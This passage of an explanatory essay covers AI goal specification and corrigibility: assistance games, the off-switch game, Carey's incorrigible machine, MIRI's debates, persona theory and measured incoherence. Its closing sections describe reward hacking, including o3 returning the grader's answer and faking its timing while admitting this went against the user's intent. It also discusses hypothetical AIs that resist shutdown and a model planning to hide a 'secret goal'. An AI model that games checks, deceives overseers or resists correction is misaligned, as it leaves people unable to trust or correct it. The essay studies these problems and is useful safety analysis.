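Loosemore expected the repaired machine to be a "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", a system in which many small parts adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Its values would be spread over the whole system, so one badly worded goal couldn't ruin everything. He said there were no human-level examples of the logical machines in the scare stories, but there were about seven billion human-level swarm systems, namely people. This was a good reason to doubt that future AI would run on a few lines of explicit goals, and large language models are much closer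 to his swarm. But although all people are sensitive to context, some are swindlers, so people aren't good evidence that such a mind does what others mean.

He also argued, more practically, that a planning method that came up with dopamine drips would produce nonsense throughout the machine's development, so the machine would never learn enough to outsmart anyone. That is plausible for a machine that misjudges evidence, but the clip agent could build a factory that nobody wants without being wrong about anything.

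### Can a goal correct itself?

Loosemore's idea of a check that is part of the goal deserves more credit than his opponents gave it, because a goal can make what is valuable depend on a fact the agent has yet to learn. Yudkowsky, in *Moral uncertainty*, describes an agent for which eating cake is worth 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. This agent has a reason to study political history, because it can learn there how much cake is worth. If the value depends instead on the wishes of the people around it, the agent has a reason to study those people and take their protests seriously.

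The agent can correct only so much in this way. Reading history will improve its estimate of the value of cake, but it can't learn from history that cake has nothing to do with Kennedy, because it uses the rule linking the two to judge the evidence.

The same limit applies to Loosemore's check. He reports that Yudkowsky thought code for checking with the programmers was an extremely good idea, but worried about how anyone would write it. A machine whose goal is to maximize the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this odd, and asked why a machine that was supposed to check with the programmers before it acted would rewire them before asking.

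The answer depends on the form of the check. If the programmers' approval is a score that the machine tries to raise, rewiring them is one way to raise it. If the check is a rule against doing anything until the programmers have agreed, rewiring them also needs their agreement, and Loosemore is right that the machine would break its own rule by doing it without asking. Somebody still has to write that rule, and the machine will follow it even if it contains a mistake. The writer would have to decide, for instance, whether an extremely persuasive explanation counts as asking the programmers or as a gentler way of rewiring them.

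### Machines that have reason to ask

The natural next step is to make "do what we mean" the goal. The best-developed version is Russell's "assistance game". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, defines it as a game that a person and a robot play together. Both receive rewards according to the person's reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for her. The robot does not know this function at the start.

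The robot has to work out what people want, mainly by watching them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the principle that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a goal that would explain someone's actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a goal and looks for ways to achieve it.

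*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a babysitting robot that takes the children to the park every Saturday. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother barricades the door and screams at the robot not to go. A robot with the fixed goal of going to the park on Saturdays tries to get past her, but one playing an assistance game takes the barricade as evidence about what she wants and stays home. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define, the person does better if she sometimes acts to teach the robot what she wants, rather than just doing what would be best if she were alone.

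The same researchers used this approach to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed, the robot is considering an action whose value to the person it doesn't know. It can take the action at once, which may mean disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off. If she is rational, she allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. Then:

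advantage of asking = the smaller of (expected gain from good actions) and (expected harm from bad actions)

The assistant in the factory example expects a gain of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and a harm of 0.4 × 20 = 8. Dropping the plan is therefore better than acting without asking, and asking is worth 6 more than dropping it. The advantage of asking can never be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. So the robot has a reason to leave the off switch alone, even though nobody programmed it to respect off switches.

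Asking is worthwhile because of the information in the answer. If the answer came from a coin with a 60 per cent chance of landing on "yes", asking would be worth 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and the assistant would do better to drop the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly point out that a robot learns its plan was probably bad when its owner reaches for the switch, but learns nothing about the plan when lightning switches it off.

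This also means that whether the robot asks depends on how well people answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. They think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. They model human error by assuming that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. It is cruder, but makes the arithmetic easier, to assume that people give the wrong answer a fixed share of the time. The table uses this assumption to show how often they can be wrong before the assistant stops asking them.

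| Assistant's confidence that people would approve | Value of going ahead | Value of asking people who are never wrong | Share of wrong answers at which it stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

At 60 per cent confidence, the assistant would tolerate very poor advice, but at 99 per cent it would stop consulting people who are wrong one time in thirty. If its confidence is justified, this is what a good assistant should do, and the toddler gets to preschool. If its confidence is mistaken, people lose the chance to tell it so when they most need to.

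### When the machine has learned enough

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI turned this into a general objection, the problem of "fully updated deference". The machine defers to people because they know something it doesn't, so it loses that reason to defer once it has learned everything it expects to learn from them.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the problem using an AI with three equally likely theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue was wrong. Suppose the right product is worth 100 to it and the wrong one nothing. Whether it guesses between the other two or makes half of each, it can expect 50. If it expects people to achieve 70 on their own, it will let the programmer switch it off.

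MIRI objects that the AI could do better by refusing to let the programmer switch it off, continuing to study people until it knows which product they want, and then making that product, for a value of 100. A far-sighted AI would see this option at once and could start protecting itself before it had finished learning.

If people want one of the three products, they will at least get it. The post's joke version has a worse ending. The programmers have only partly succeeded, and their AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Its interest in what people want is sincere but covers only the colour. The programmers try to persuade it to shut down by pointing out that it isn't sure of the colour. It asks them, and they say red. It thanks them, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

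In a written reply that the post reproduces, Russell said that this misunderstood the proposal. An AI could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers gave it a prior (the possibilities it considers and their probabilities) that ruled out everything except paperclips in one of three colours. He also denied that the AI could safely assume people would let it keep observing. Observing is an action like any other, and people may object if it uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line, so the AI should ask about that too. He saw no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

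Yudkowsky answered that the AI stops asking, even if it is still uncertain, when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering. It then acts on the average of the possibilities that remain. The factory example works the same way. If people always answer correctly, asking beats going ahead by 20 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the assistant's confidence that they would approve. If the delay from each question subtracts 1 from that advantage, the assistant stops asking once *p* passes 95 per cent. Yudkowsky expected that any learning rule people now know how to write would stop at an average far from what they value.

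Defenders of assistance games can reply that an AI with so much at stake would be very slow to stop gathering evidence. If it had a billion years ahead of it, spending a thousand of them on one question would take a millionth of its time. That would be worthwhile if there were more than about one chance in a million that the answer would double the value of everything it did afterwards. People also supply a great deal of evidence that they don't want to die, and an AI would have to learn very badly to miss it. This reply is strong as long as more observation would reveal the mistake. The post concluded that the two sides disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nothing could correct.

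### A mistake in one sign

An AI can make such a mistake even with a more plausible prior than one full of paperclips. Carey (2017), whose work MIRI supported, gives a small example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) A machine chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to a person, and a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to her, depending on what she is like. The machine does not know which, but can learn from her instructions.

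In one case out of ten, the programmers have put a plus sign in the reward function where there should be a minus. The faulty machine then calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action no matter what she tells it. This costs her 50 in 5 per cent of cases, or 2.5 on average. She can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so she would do better not to use the machine.

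An off switch doesn't help if the machine can decide whether to obey it. The faulty machine believes that the risky action is good for its user whatever she is like, so it can only interpret her order to stop as one of the rare mistakes it expects people to make. It is uncertain about her in other ways and willing to learn, as Russell recommends, but it isn't uncertain about whether the action helps or harms her.

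Carey then tried a machine programmed to obey every shutdown order, whatever it believes. The person can now tell it to take the safe action, and can shut it down if it disobeys. She gets 1 when the machine is sound and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9. This works until the faulty machine finds a route to its goal that avoids the places where she can shut it down.

The programmers might try rewarding the machine for shutting down. If they offer a large reward, even a machine that works properly will shut itself down and do nothing useful. They could instead offer exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on, but then very small differences determine what it does. The machine will let the programmers use the off switch if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, but will avoid the switch if doing so brings a tiny gain, perhaps because it can use the switch's parts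 for something else.

According to the off-switch result, a machine with the right reward function and the right prior will let people correct it. Carey's examples show that this leaves out the machines for which people mainly want an off switch, those in which something has gone wrong, perhaps in the reward function or the prior. The examples don't show how often programmers would make such mistakes, and testing might well catch a flipped sign. Carey argued that shutdown should depend on a much smaller part of the system, such as a single module that engineers have verified, so that it would still work if they had made mistakes elsewhere.

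Russell responded to the problem of small mistakes by supposing that the prior leaves out the truth but includes something so close to it that people get 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had. He said this would still probably be far better than they could manage without help. He is surely right about a mistake that loses only 0.1 per cent of the value, but a small mistake in writing down a goal can lose a great deal of it. Carey's programmers got one character wrong, and the designers of the paperclip community's objective left out only farmland.

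Researchers who work on shutdown therefore often want more than an assistance game guarantees. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Soares and colleagues originally wanted a "corrigible" agent that tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, and tends to repair its safety measures if they break. A machine in an assistance game does these things only while its beliefs about people give it reason to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* relaxes the standard, requiring the agent to respect shutdown requests only in specified circumstances. That would handle the case of the toddler in the car if somebody specifies the circumstances correctly.

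### What the goal has to point to

Astral Codex Ten's post also raised a more basic difficulty. An assistance game doesn't require anyone to write down human preferences, but the rule by which the machine learns them still has to be written down correctly. Russell thought this understated the progress. He argued that if someone asks you to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, writing down a square-root algorithm and proving it correct does more than restate the problem. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he denied that anyone had a rule that would work.

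The comparison is partly fair, but a square root is easy to check by multiplying it by itself, and it is harder to say how to check an answer about what people want. The post's example is a day its writer spent rewriting the same article while frowning and cursing at the keyboard. A machine that assumed his behaviour showed what he wanted might conclude that he liked deleting articles. To do better, it needs a theory of when people's actions reflect what they want and when they reflect tiredness or a mistake. Its designers have to supply that theory or a reliable way of learning it.

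Timing is also a problem, and it was the centre of Bensinger's essay. He imagined a "seed" AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. Its programmers would like to tell it, "When you are clever enough to understand what we mean, do that," but the seed doesn't yet understand the sentence. They have to give it signs for recognizing what they mean, and they choose those signs with their own imperfect understanding. The superintelligence will eventually understand the programmers perfectly, including where they chose badly, but by then it will be pursuing whatever the signs led it to pursue. The programmers can't use its understanding to design the seed, because the superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

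"Do what we mean" can therefore serve as a goal only if the machine first understands what people mean, and someone then connects its motives to that understanding while they can still correct it. If they try too early, the machine ends up with a crude substitute. If they wait too long, they may face something like the clip agent, which understands them very well but doesn't want a new goal.

Even if developers connect a machine's motives to its understanding of people at the right moment, they could connect them to the wrong part of it. A machine that understands people can predict what they want, what they will say they want, and what they will approve after reading a flattering report.

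Yudkowsky thought that developers couldn't yet make a machine care even about paperclips. They can reward it when a webcam shows a picture of paperclips, but it may then learn to care about the picture instead. He said that nobody knew how to direct such a machine at the actual paperclips beyond the camera. Human judges could help by saying which things are paperclips, as long as the machine couldn't fool or smash them.

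Russell replied that this was true of deep learning, in which developers adjust a network until it behaves as they want, but not of all AI. Older programs search explicitly for whatever goal the programmer wrote down, and he pointed out that the game-playing system AlphaZero still contains such a search. Future systems might combine the two methods. Yudkowsky granted that developers can train powerful systems that appear to pursue a crisp goal in a crisply defined environment. Go is such an environment, because its rules define winning exactly. Nobody has an equally exact definition of doing what someone meant, so programmers could not write that goal down even for a program that searches for exactly what they wrote.

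Since Bensinger wrote, large language models have changed the order of events by learning a great deal about what people mean before anyone trains them to act as assistants. Developers therefore don't have to give a goal to a seed AI that understands nothing. But they usually connect a model's understanding to its behaviour by scoring its answers, and a model can score well either by doing what people meant or by doing something the scorer mistakes for it.

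## Do the examples fit systems trained on human language?

Many people who use language models every day see no resemblance to the paperclip maximizer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post from July 2026, says the story has been "something of a whipping boy" in AI safety circles for the past five years. The post acknowledges that some of the complaints are fair, because a real failure would be more complicated than the story. But critics also thought that language models had made the idea obsolete, because these models just predict text, so a model told by its developers to imitate a nice person will be nice.

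Critics say the examples caricature language models, for four reasons. Nobody writes a single goal into a language model. The model learns what people mean before anyone trains it to act. It shows no sign of maximizing one quantity without limit. Its conduct comes from a trained character, or from habits, rather than from a plan to bring something about. These claims are quite accurate for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. It is harder to say how accurate they are for an agent that works on a task for hours.

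### The request and the score

The first part of the charge is correct, since no line in a language model's code specifies its final goal. But people still set objectives for these systems in two places.

A language model's behaviour depends both on the text it receives in use, which includes the user's request and any standing instructions from the company, and on the score that developers used during training to decide which behaviour to reinforce. Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The developers trained the agent on thousands of similar jobs and scored it by running automatic tests on the repaired program, because nobody could read that much code. A program usually passes because the bug is gone, but an agent can sometimes pass by deleting the test that fails, or by writing code that gives the right answers only to the inputs in the tests. If such tricks earned points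 in training, the agent may use them on the customer's program even though it understood the request and the request was sound.

The Midas legend, the coffee robot and the order for "as many paperclips as possible" all seem to be about badly worded requests. Listeners therefore reply that people should choose their words better, or that a clever machine will interpret them sensibly. Today's models usually do interpret requests sensibly, but most of the worry about modern systems concerns the training score, which developers choose before any user makes a request. In the coding example, the developer is in Midas's position, having asked for programs that pass tests and received them.

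A model doesn't necessarily adopt the score as its goal either. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small network to find cheese in virtual mazes. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network went past it to the top-right corner. The score had rewarded exactly what the researchers wanted, so the objective wasn't misspecified, but the network still learned an unintended goal.

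*AI Goals Forecast* is a supplement to AI 2027, a detailed story about how superintelligence might arrive. It lists possible sources of the goals of "Agent-3", an imagined system that can do an AI engineer's job. Kokotajlo and two colleagues, Thomas and Eli, each estimated how likely each source was to feature prominently. The estimates add up to more than 100 per cent because several sources can matter at once.

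| Possible source of Agent-3's goals | Kokotajlo | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specifications and instructions | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| The training score | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with a high score, or that help with most tasks | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

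These are guesses by people who call themselves extremely uncertain, and two of them differ by a factor of ten on whether the agent would care about its score. I would put little weight on any single figure. — 

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, made a similar point about the goals themselves in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that "anything you say individually will be unlikely", which applies to making paperclips as much as to any other goal.

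### The dispute over GPT-4

The second part of the charge, that models learn what people mean before anyone trains them to act, led to a long argument in 2023. Matthew Barnett thought it counted against MIRI's earlier warnings, but he began *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) by saying that MIRI had never expected AIs to fail to understand human values. His claim was about what MIRI called value identification, which falls between understanding values and caring about them. It means picking out good outcomes in a form that people can use. An AI that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent. But if people had a function that gave the value of any outcome, they could in principle give it to a machine that maximizes whatever function it receives.

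Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to providing such a function, about as reliably as an ordinary person. Anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer. It also generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said. He concluded that one of the two problems MIRI had described was easier than MIRI had thought, even if nobody had solved the other.

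Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. The hard part, he said, was shaping its preferences. Barnett answered that he had never said otherwise, and for much of the discussion each side was refuting a claim the other had not made.

Both sides can find support in the older texts. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. A year earlier, he had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Anyone who heard or read this could fairly conclude that specifying the objective was a large part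 of the problem.

But MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, says that a system must be built to pursue the intended goal as well as being able to work it out. The same passage says that nobody could plausibly write out an operator's full intentions, even for simple tasks, and that a machine would have to learn them from data, as programs learn to recognize cats. So MIRI had described both difficulties and suggested roughly the approach that later enabled systems to work out intended goals.

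MIRI did misjudge the timing. Bensinger wrote that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and that this had changed some of their views. He also said that MIRI should have been more explicit about the problem of getting a system to adopt an objective at all. "The difficulty was always caring" therefore oversimplifies the older texts. Caring was always one of the difficulties, but some of MIRI's best-known illustrations were about the difficulty of specifying the right objective.

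The participants also disagreed about how much GPT-4's abilities would help. Human values are complicated, so a machine is unlikely to acquire them by chance. One participant summarised Barnett's view as being that a program could now point to them with a very short instruction: call GPT and ask it what's good. Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. A sceptic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and doesn't solve anything. Others objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model's understanding could be part of the machine's own thinking.

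The objectors were right about the telephone. But a machine that searches hard for outcomes the language model rates highly may find some that the model has rated wrongly. One joke in the wider debate was that such a machine would turn the Earth into copies of a nonsense word known for making GPT models malfunction. The same problem arises with the gas main in Yudkowsky's burning building, although the language model provides a much better description of the wish.

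Another of MIRI's defenders said that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but a machine with bad preferences may predict just as well as one with good preferences. A critic answered that developers decide what training penalizes, so if half the examples reward decent behaviour, training will push against indecent behaviour as firmly as against mistakes about chemistry. The defender replied that a machine whose real aim was to calculate digits of pi could behave perfectly in training if it believed this would help it later. That is possible, but it assumes a machine that already has a separate aim and plans around it, and nobody in the discussion showed that GPT-4 was one.

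Most of the argument was about what people had written ten years before, but the most useful suggestion, from Vojta Kovarik, who sympathized with MIRI, was a test of how models behave. He said that current models do care about our preferences, and that the problem is getting powerful AIs to keep caring under much heavier optimization. He would become more optimistic if developers could make models that resisted jailbreaks without extra filters on inputs or outputs.

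### A character with a secret goal

A popular explanation for why chatbots are so unlike paperclip maximizers is that users are interacting with a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on the blog of Anthropic's alignment researchers, sets out this view. To predict text well, a model has to simulate the people in it. If a story says that Linda has asked David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, the model can't continue the story sensibly without keeping track of what each of them wants. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. On this view, a chatbot doesn't maximize a quantity any more than a character in a novel does.

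The theory explains some odd experimental results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The only obvious connection is that somebody who slips security holes into a program is more likely to be malicious. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, the effect disappears, because writing it is then no longer a sign of bad character.

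In one example, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", then planned how to hide this. The researchers find it extremely implausible that its training rewarded an interest in paperclips. They think the model was playing an AI with a secret and chose the sort of secret that AIs have in stories. Bostrom's paperclip example had become part of the text from which models learn what an AI is like.

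The character theory supports the charge that the examples are caricatures, because a character can have many motives and can leave a job half done. It is less reassuring about safety, because human writing is full of villains and the experiment with insecure code shows that narrow bad training can bring one out. Marks and colleagues also say they are unsure how complete the theory is. The possibilities range from a network that has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask to one that has no aims and runs the Assistant much as a computer runs a program.

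### Machines that only partly pursue a goal

In August 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Katja Grace questioned in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* whether real systems would be maximizers. Grace (2022) points out that "goal-directed" covers very different machines. A perfect maximizer has a reason to seize anything that might raise its score, but no physical system could do all the necessary calculation, and some real agents fall much further short than others. A thermostat pushes a room towards 68 degrees, and a cleverer one might also open the windows. Only a system much closer to a perfect maximizer would fund research and build a mining empire to maintain that temperature.

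Grace suggests that many useful machines could stay near the thermostat end of the range. She imagines a robot made of a huge number of rules such as "if your body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to make houses tidy, and nothing in it would lead it to reflect on how to improve itself.

Grace also thinks the market may not favour extreme maximizers. Companies want machines that can pursue an objective on their own, which encourages goal-directedness. But if a strong maximizer causes disaster whenever its objective is slightly wrong, it will also cause plenty of smaller trouble, and customers won't want that. Employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Because some of the harm falls on people other than the customer, she expects machines to have more agency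 than is good for society, though not necessarily a great deal.

One reply is that a machine with inconsistent preferences will tend to fix them and become more like a maximizer. Grace gives an example in which a fix fails. A machine prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It tries to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally, but its preferences remain circular because it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace suspects that fixes usually work better than this, but she argues that someone would have to find out how strong the pressure towards consistency is in a given system, and how consistent the system must be to be dangerous.

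Yudkowsky had warned that a future shaped by nearly all human values might still be dreadful if boredom were left out, since the machine might repeat one perfect experience forever. In a related argument, Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but networks trained on photographs almost never do. The earlier example of the hundred hectares partly supports her argument, since leaving out the farmland did far more harm than counting it at half its worth.

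The comparison works best for systems that imitate, such as a network that draws a typical face. Searching instead for the face that a face detector scores highest can produce very strange pictures. Grace is probably right if AIs learn values as well as they learn faces and then behave like typical decent people. But even small errors in the learned values could matter a great deal if AIs search hard for whatever scores best on them.

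Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how consistent models' mistakes are. Suppose a machine should make 100 paperclips. One machine always makes 103. Another makes 97 half the time and 103 the other half. Both miss by three every time, but only the first has a consistent tendency to make too many. The researchers split errors in the same way:

error = bias² + variance

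The first machine has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, and the second has no bias and a variance of 9. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first machine and 1 for the second.

The researchers generally took at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. Even among answers to the same question, the longer ones were more inconsistent, though about as many were right, so the pattern was not only due to hard questions needing more thought. Larger models made fewer mistakes overall. Their mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller models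 on easy questions, but as inconsistent or more so on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That counts against the paperclip story, but not heavily, because the models date from 2025 and most of the tasks had a right answer and offered little reason to pursue anything else. Error-incoherence can also rise while a model becomes both more accurate and more consistent. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The researchers don't dismiss the Midas problem, since they think their results make reward hacking and misspecified goals relatively more important to study.

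### Plans and habits

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the argument about maximizers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn described the essay as a warning about AI's imminent risks (2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Amodei takes the possibility of dangerous AI seriously, but he rejects the claim that it will inevitably seek power. He thinks this claim depends on a hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's researchers, he says, have found them to be much more psychologically complex.

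A response in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong page about the essay, says this is the conclusion of a careful argument, not a hidden assumption. A machine may value many things and still behave as though it valued one. If its satisfaction with each thing levels off at a different rate, it will end up devoting nearly all its resources to the one that levels off most slowly.

The mathematics is right. Suppose a machine spends *a* units on one thing and *b* on another, and tries to maximize:

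score = −1/a − 1/√b

Both parts rise towards zero, the second more slowly. With about 27 units to spend, the machine does best by putting 59 per cent into the second thing. With about 100 million, it puts in 99 per cent, but its spending on the first thing still grows from about 11 units to 1.4 million. If the first thing is human welfare, people might do very well on 1 per cent of such a large total. The serious danger is still that the machine's values leave people out altogether, as the community's optimizer left out farmland. The example also assumes that the machine maximizes a fixed score, and Amodei doubts that models do this.

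Some of his readers argued about that. One said that seeking power is useful in markets, biology and war, whatever anyone thinks about AI. On this view, a system that never seeks power will be too weak for what people want, or somebody will build a stronger one that does. Another answered with the example of a programming agent, which may understand that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing the program. But if training has shaped it to think about code when somebody asks for code, it won't act on that knowledge, just as a person can find no fault in an argument for seizing power and still do something else.

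Humans evidently think in both ways. Nobody reaches the Moon without working backwards from the goal, but experts in most fields see the right move at once, and novices who try to reason everything out do worse. The first reader said it hardly mattered which sort of thinking came naturally to early AIs, since competition would reward the planners. This may be true in the long run, but a claim about which AIs people will build and which will win doesn't show that a given programming agent is secretly a planner. The defence of shaped thinking also has a limit, as its author acknowledged, because training can shape an agent to seek power too.

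### Training agents to succeed

Whether today's systems stay like chatbots depends on what companies train them to do. AI 2027 argued that the mildness of early language models was temporary. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the argument, early models could answer a question but couldn't carry out a long task. Companies wanted systems that could, so they would add training on coding, hacking and games to the training on text. Models would still learn to imitate people from the text, but the new training would also teach them to pursue success.

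The post describes this wanting at several levels. An agent might want to succeed at the task in front of it, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, or to gain abilities that help with tasks in general. The second can look silly. In about 5 per cent of unrelated conversations, GPT-5.1 silently opened a calculator and added 1 and 1, apparently because training had rewarded using it. This was a habit rather than a plan, but it came from the training score, not from anything a user said.

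A little arithmetic shows when training would favour cheating. Suppose an agent that works honestly succeeds on a share *h* of its tasks. An agent that always cheats passes every time unless a checker catches it, which happens in a share *c* of cases and earns nothing. Honesty then scores *h* on average and cheating scores 1 − *c*, so:

training favours honesty only if c > 1 − h

If honest work succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the checkers need to catch more than one cheat in ten. If the tasks are so hard that honest work succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, they need to catch more than eight in ten. So as companies train agents on harder tasks, they need better checking to maintain the same protection against cheating.

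But the pressure may be weak. If an agent could cheat on only 10 tasks in 1,000, and honest work succeeds 90 per cent of the time, uncaught cheating would raise its average score from 0.900 to 0.901. Kokotajlo accepts that training might end before so small a difference mattered much. He also notes that people's brains learn from reward, yet most people are not obsessed with their own reward, and that a good safety team could set traps in which cheating earns a high score. Doing what the developers wanted is also a good way to score well, so a model might learn to do that.

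He gives a subtler example of how training scores can override a written specification. Suppose the specification tells an agent to act in humanity's best interests, but most of its training consists of engineering work for the company. An agent that stopped to ask whether humanity would be better off if the company slowed down would finish fewer tasks and score lower. Training would therefore favour an agent that sincerely believed helping the company was best for everyone, even though nobody had misread the specification or meant to change it.

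Astral Codex Ten treats the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company while taking a cybersecurity test, as a textbook case of the task-success argument. But wanting to pass a test is a smaller ambition than wanting paperclips, and it may end when the test does. The argument is more worrying if training also produces the more general wants, such as wanting to gain abilities, because those don't end with any particular task.

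### How much of the story fits

Of the failures these examples are used to illustrate, literal misunderstanding fits systems trained on human language worst. Even AI 2027, which predicts serious trouble, assumes that its fictional AI Agent-3 will misread instructions only about as often as a smart human would. Critics who object to the paperclip story for this reason are right about the popular retellings, but in Bostrom's version the machine doesn't misread its instructions.

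The assumption of a single goal also fits badly. All three forecasters gave at least an 80 per cent chance that Agent-3 would pursue different goals in different situations. Kokotajlo compares this to a company that pursues profit but sends help when a disaster happens nearby. One can describe any behaviour as maximizing some very complicated quantity, so describing a machine this way gives no reason to expect that it will sacrifice everything else.

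Unlimited maximizing is harder to judge. Ordinary chatbots don't do it, and the measurements of inconsistency suggest that the models of 2025 would have been bad at it. The closest thing to a maximizer in their history is the training procedure, which adjusts a model's parameters in whatever way raises its score, regardless of what the score is meant to achieve. But that procedure stops when the developers stop it. How much of this tendency to maximize carries over to the agents it produces is an empirical question, and the answer could change as companies train them on longer and harder tasks.

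Indifference to what people meant is the part of the story that best fits language models, though in a milder form. The clip agent in the earlier example gave people's wishes no weight, and nothing about language models suggests that they do the same. Developers train them on people's wishes as well as on tests of success, and the two usually agree. An agent may therefore do what people meant in nearly every case, but fail to do so in situations where a high score during training depended on something else, even though it understands what people meant equally well in both.

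## What tests and incidents show about models that know the intent

An agent can produce the same bad result whether it misunderstood its task or understood it but did something else. To tell which happened, an investigator needs evidence both that the agent recognized what people wanted and that it did otherwise. Since 2025, evaluators have looked for both in language models. Most of their evidence comes from tests of programming and computer security, where the rules make the designers' intent fairly clear.

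### What o3 answered

One of the clearest cases comes from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a program that would do a calculation quickly on a graphics chip. The grader worked out the right answer, then ran o3's program and timed it. The program found the grader's answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

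Older examples of reward hacking don't raise this question. METR mentions a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and exploited a flaw in the scoring. The program did not know what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known how people meant it to play.

Asking o3 whether it did what the user intended hints that something is wrong, and a model might answer "no" for that reason alone. But on some other tasks where METR thought o3 had cheated, it reliably answered "yes". So the question doesn't always produce a "no", though o3's answers after honest work would be a better comparison. Where o3 answered "yes" on these tasks, it may have misunderstood what the user wanted, or it may have treated the test as a game in which finding a loophole was part of the challenge.

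A model's later statements also don't show what it was thinking at the time, but METR had some evidence about that too. It built an automatic classifier to look for signs of cheating, and OpenAI ran the classifier on o3's chain of thought (the working text a model writes before it answers) from 2,752 of METR's earlier queries. METR then read the 15 cases the classifier rated most suspicious and 10 chosen at random. In the suspicious cases, o3 had reasoned about cheating in much the same terms as it used in its visible output.

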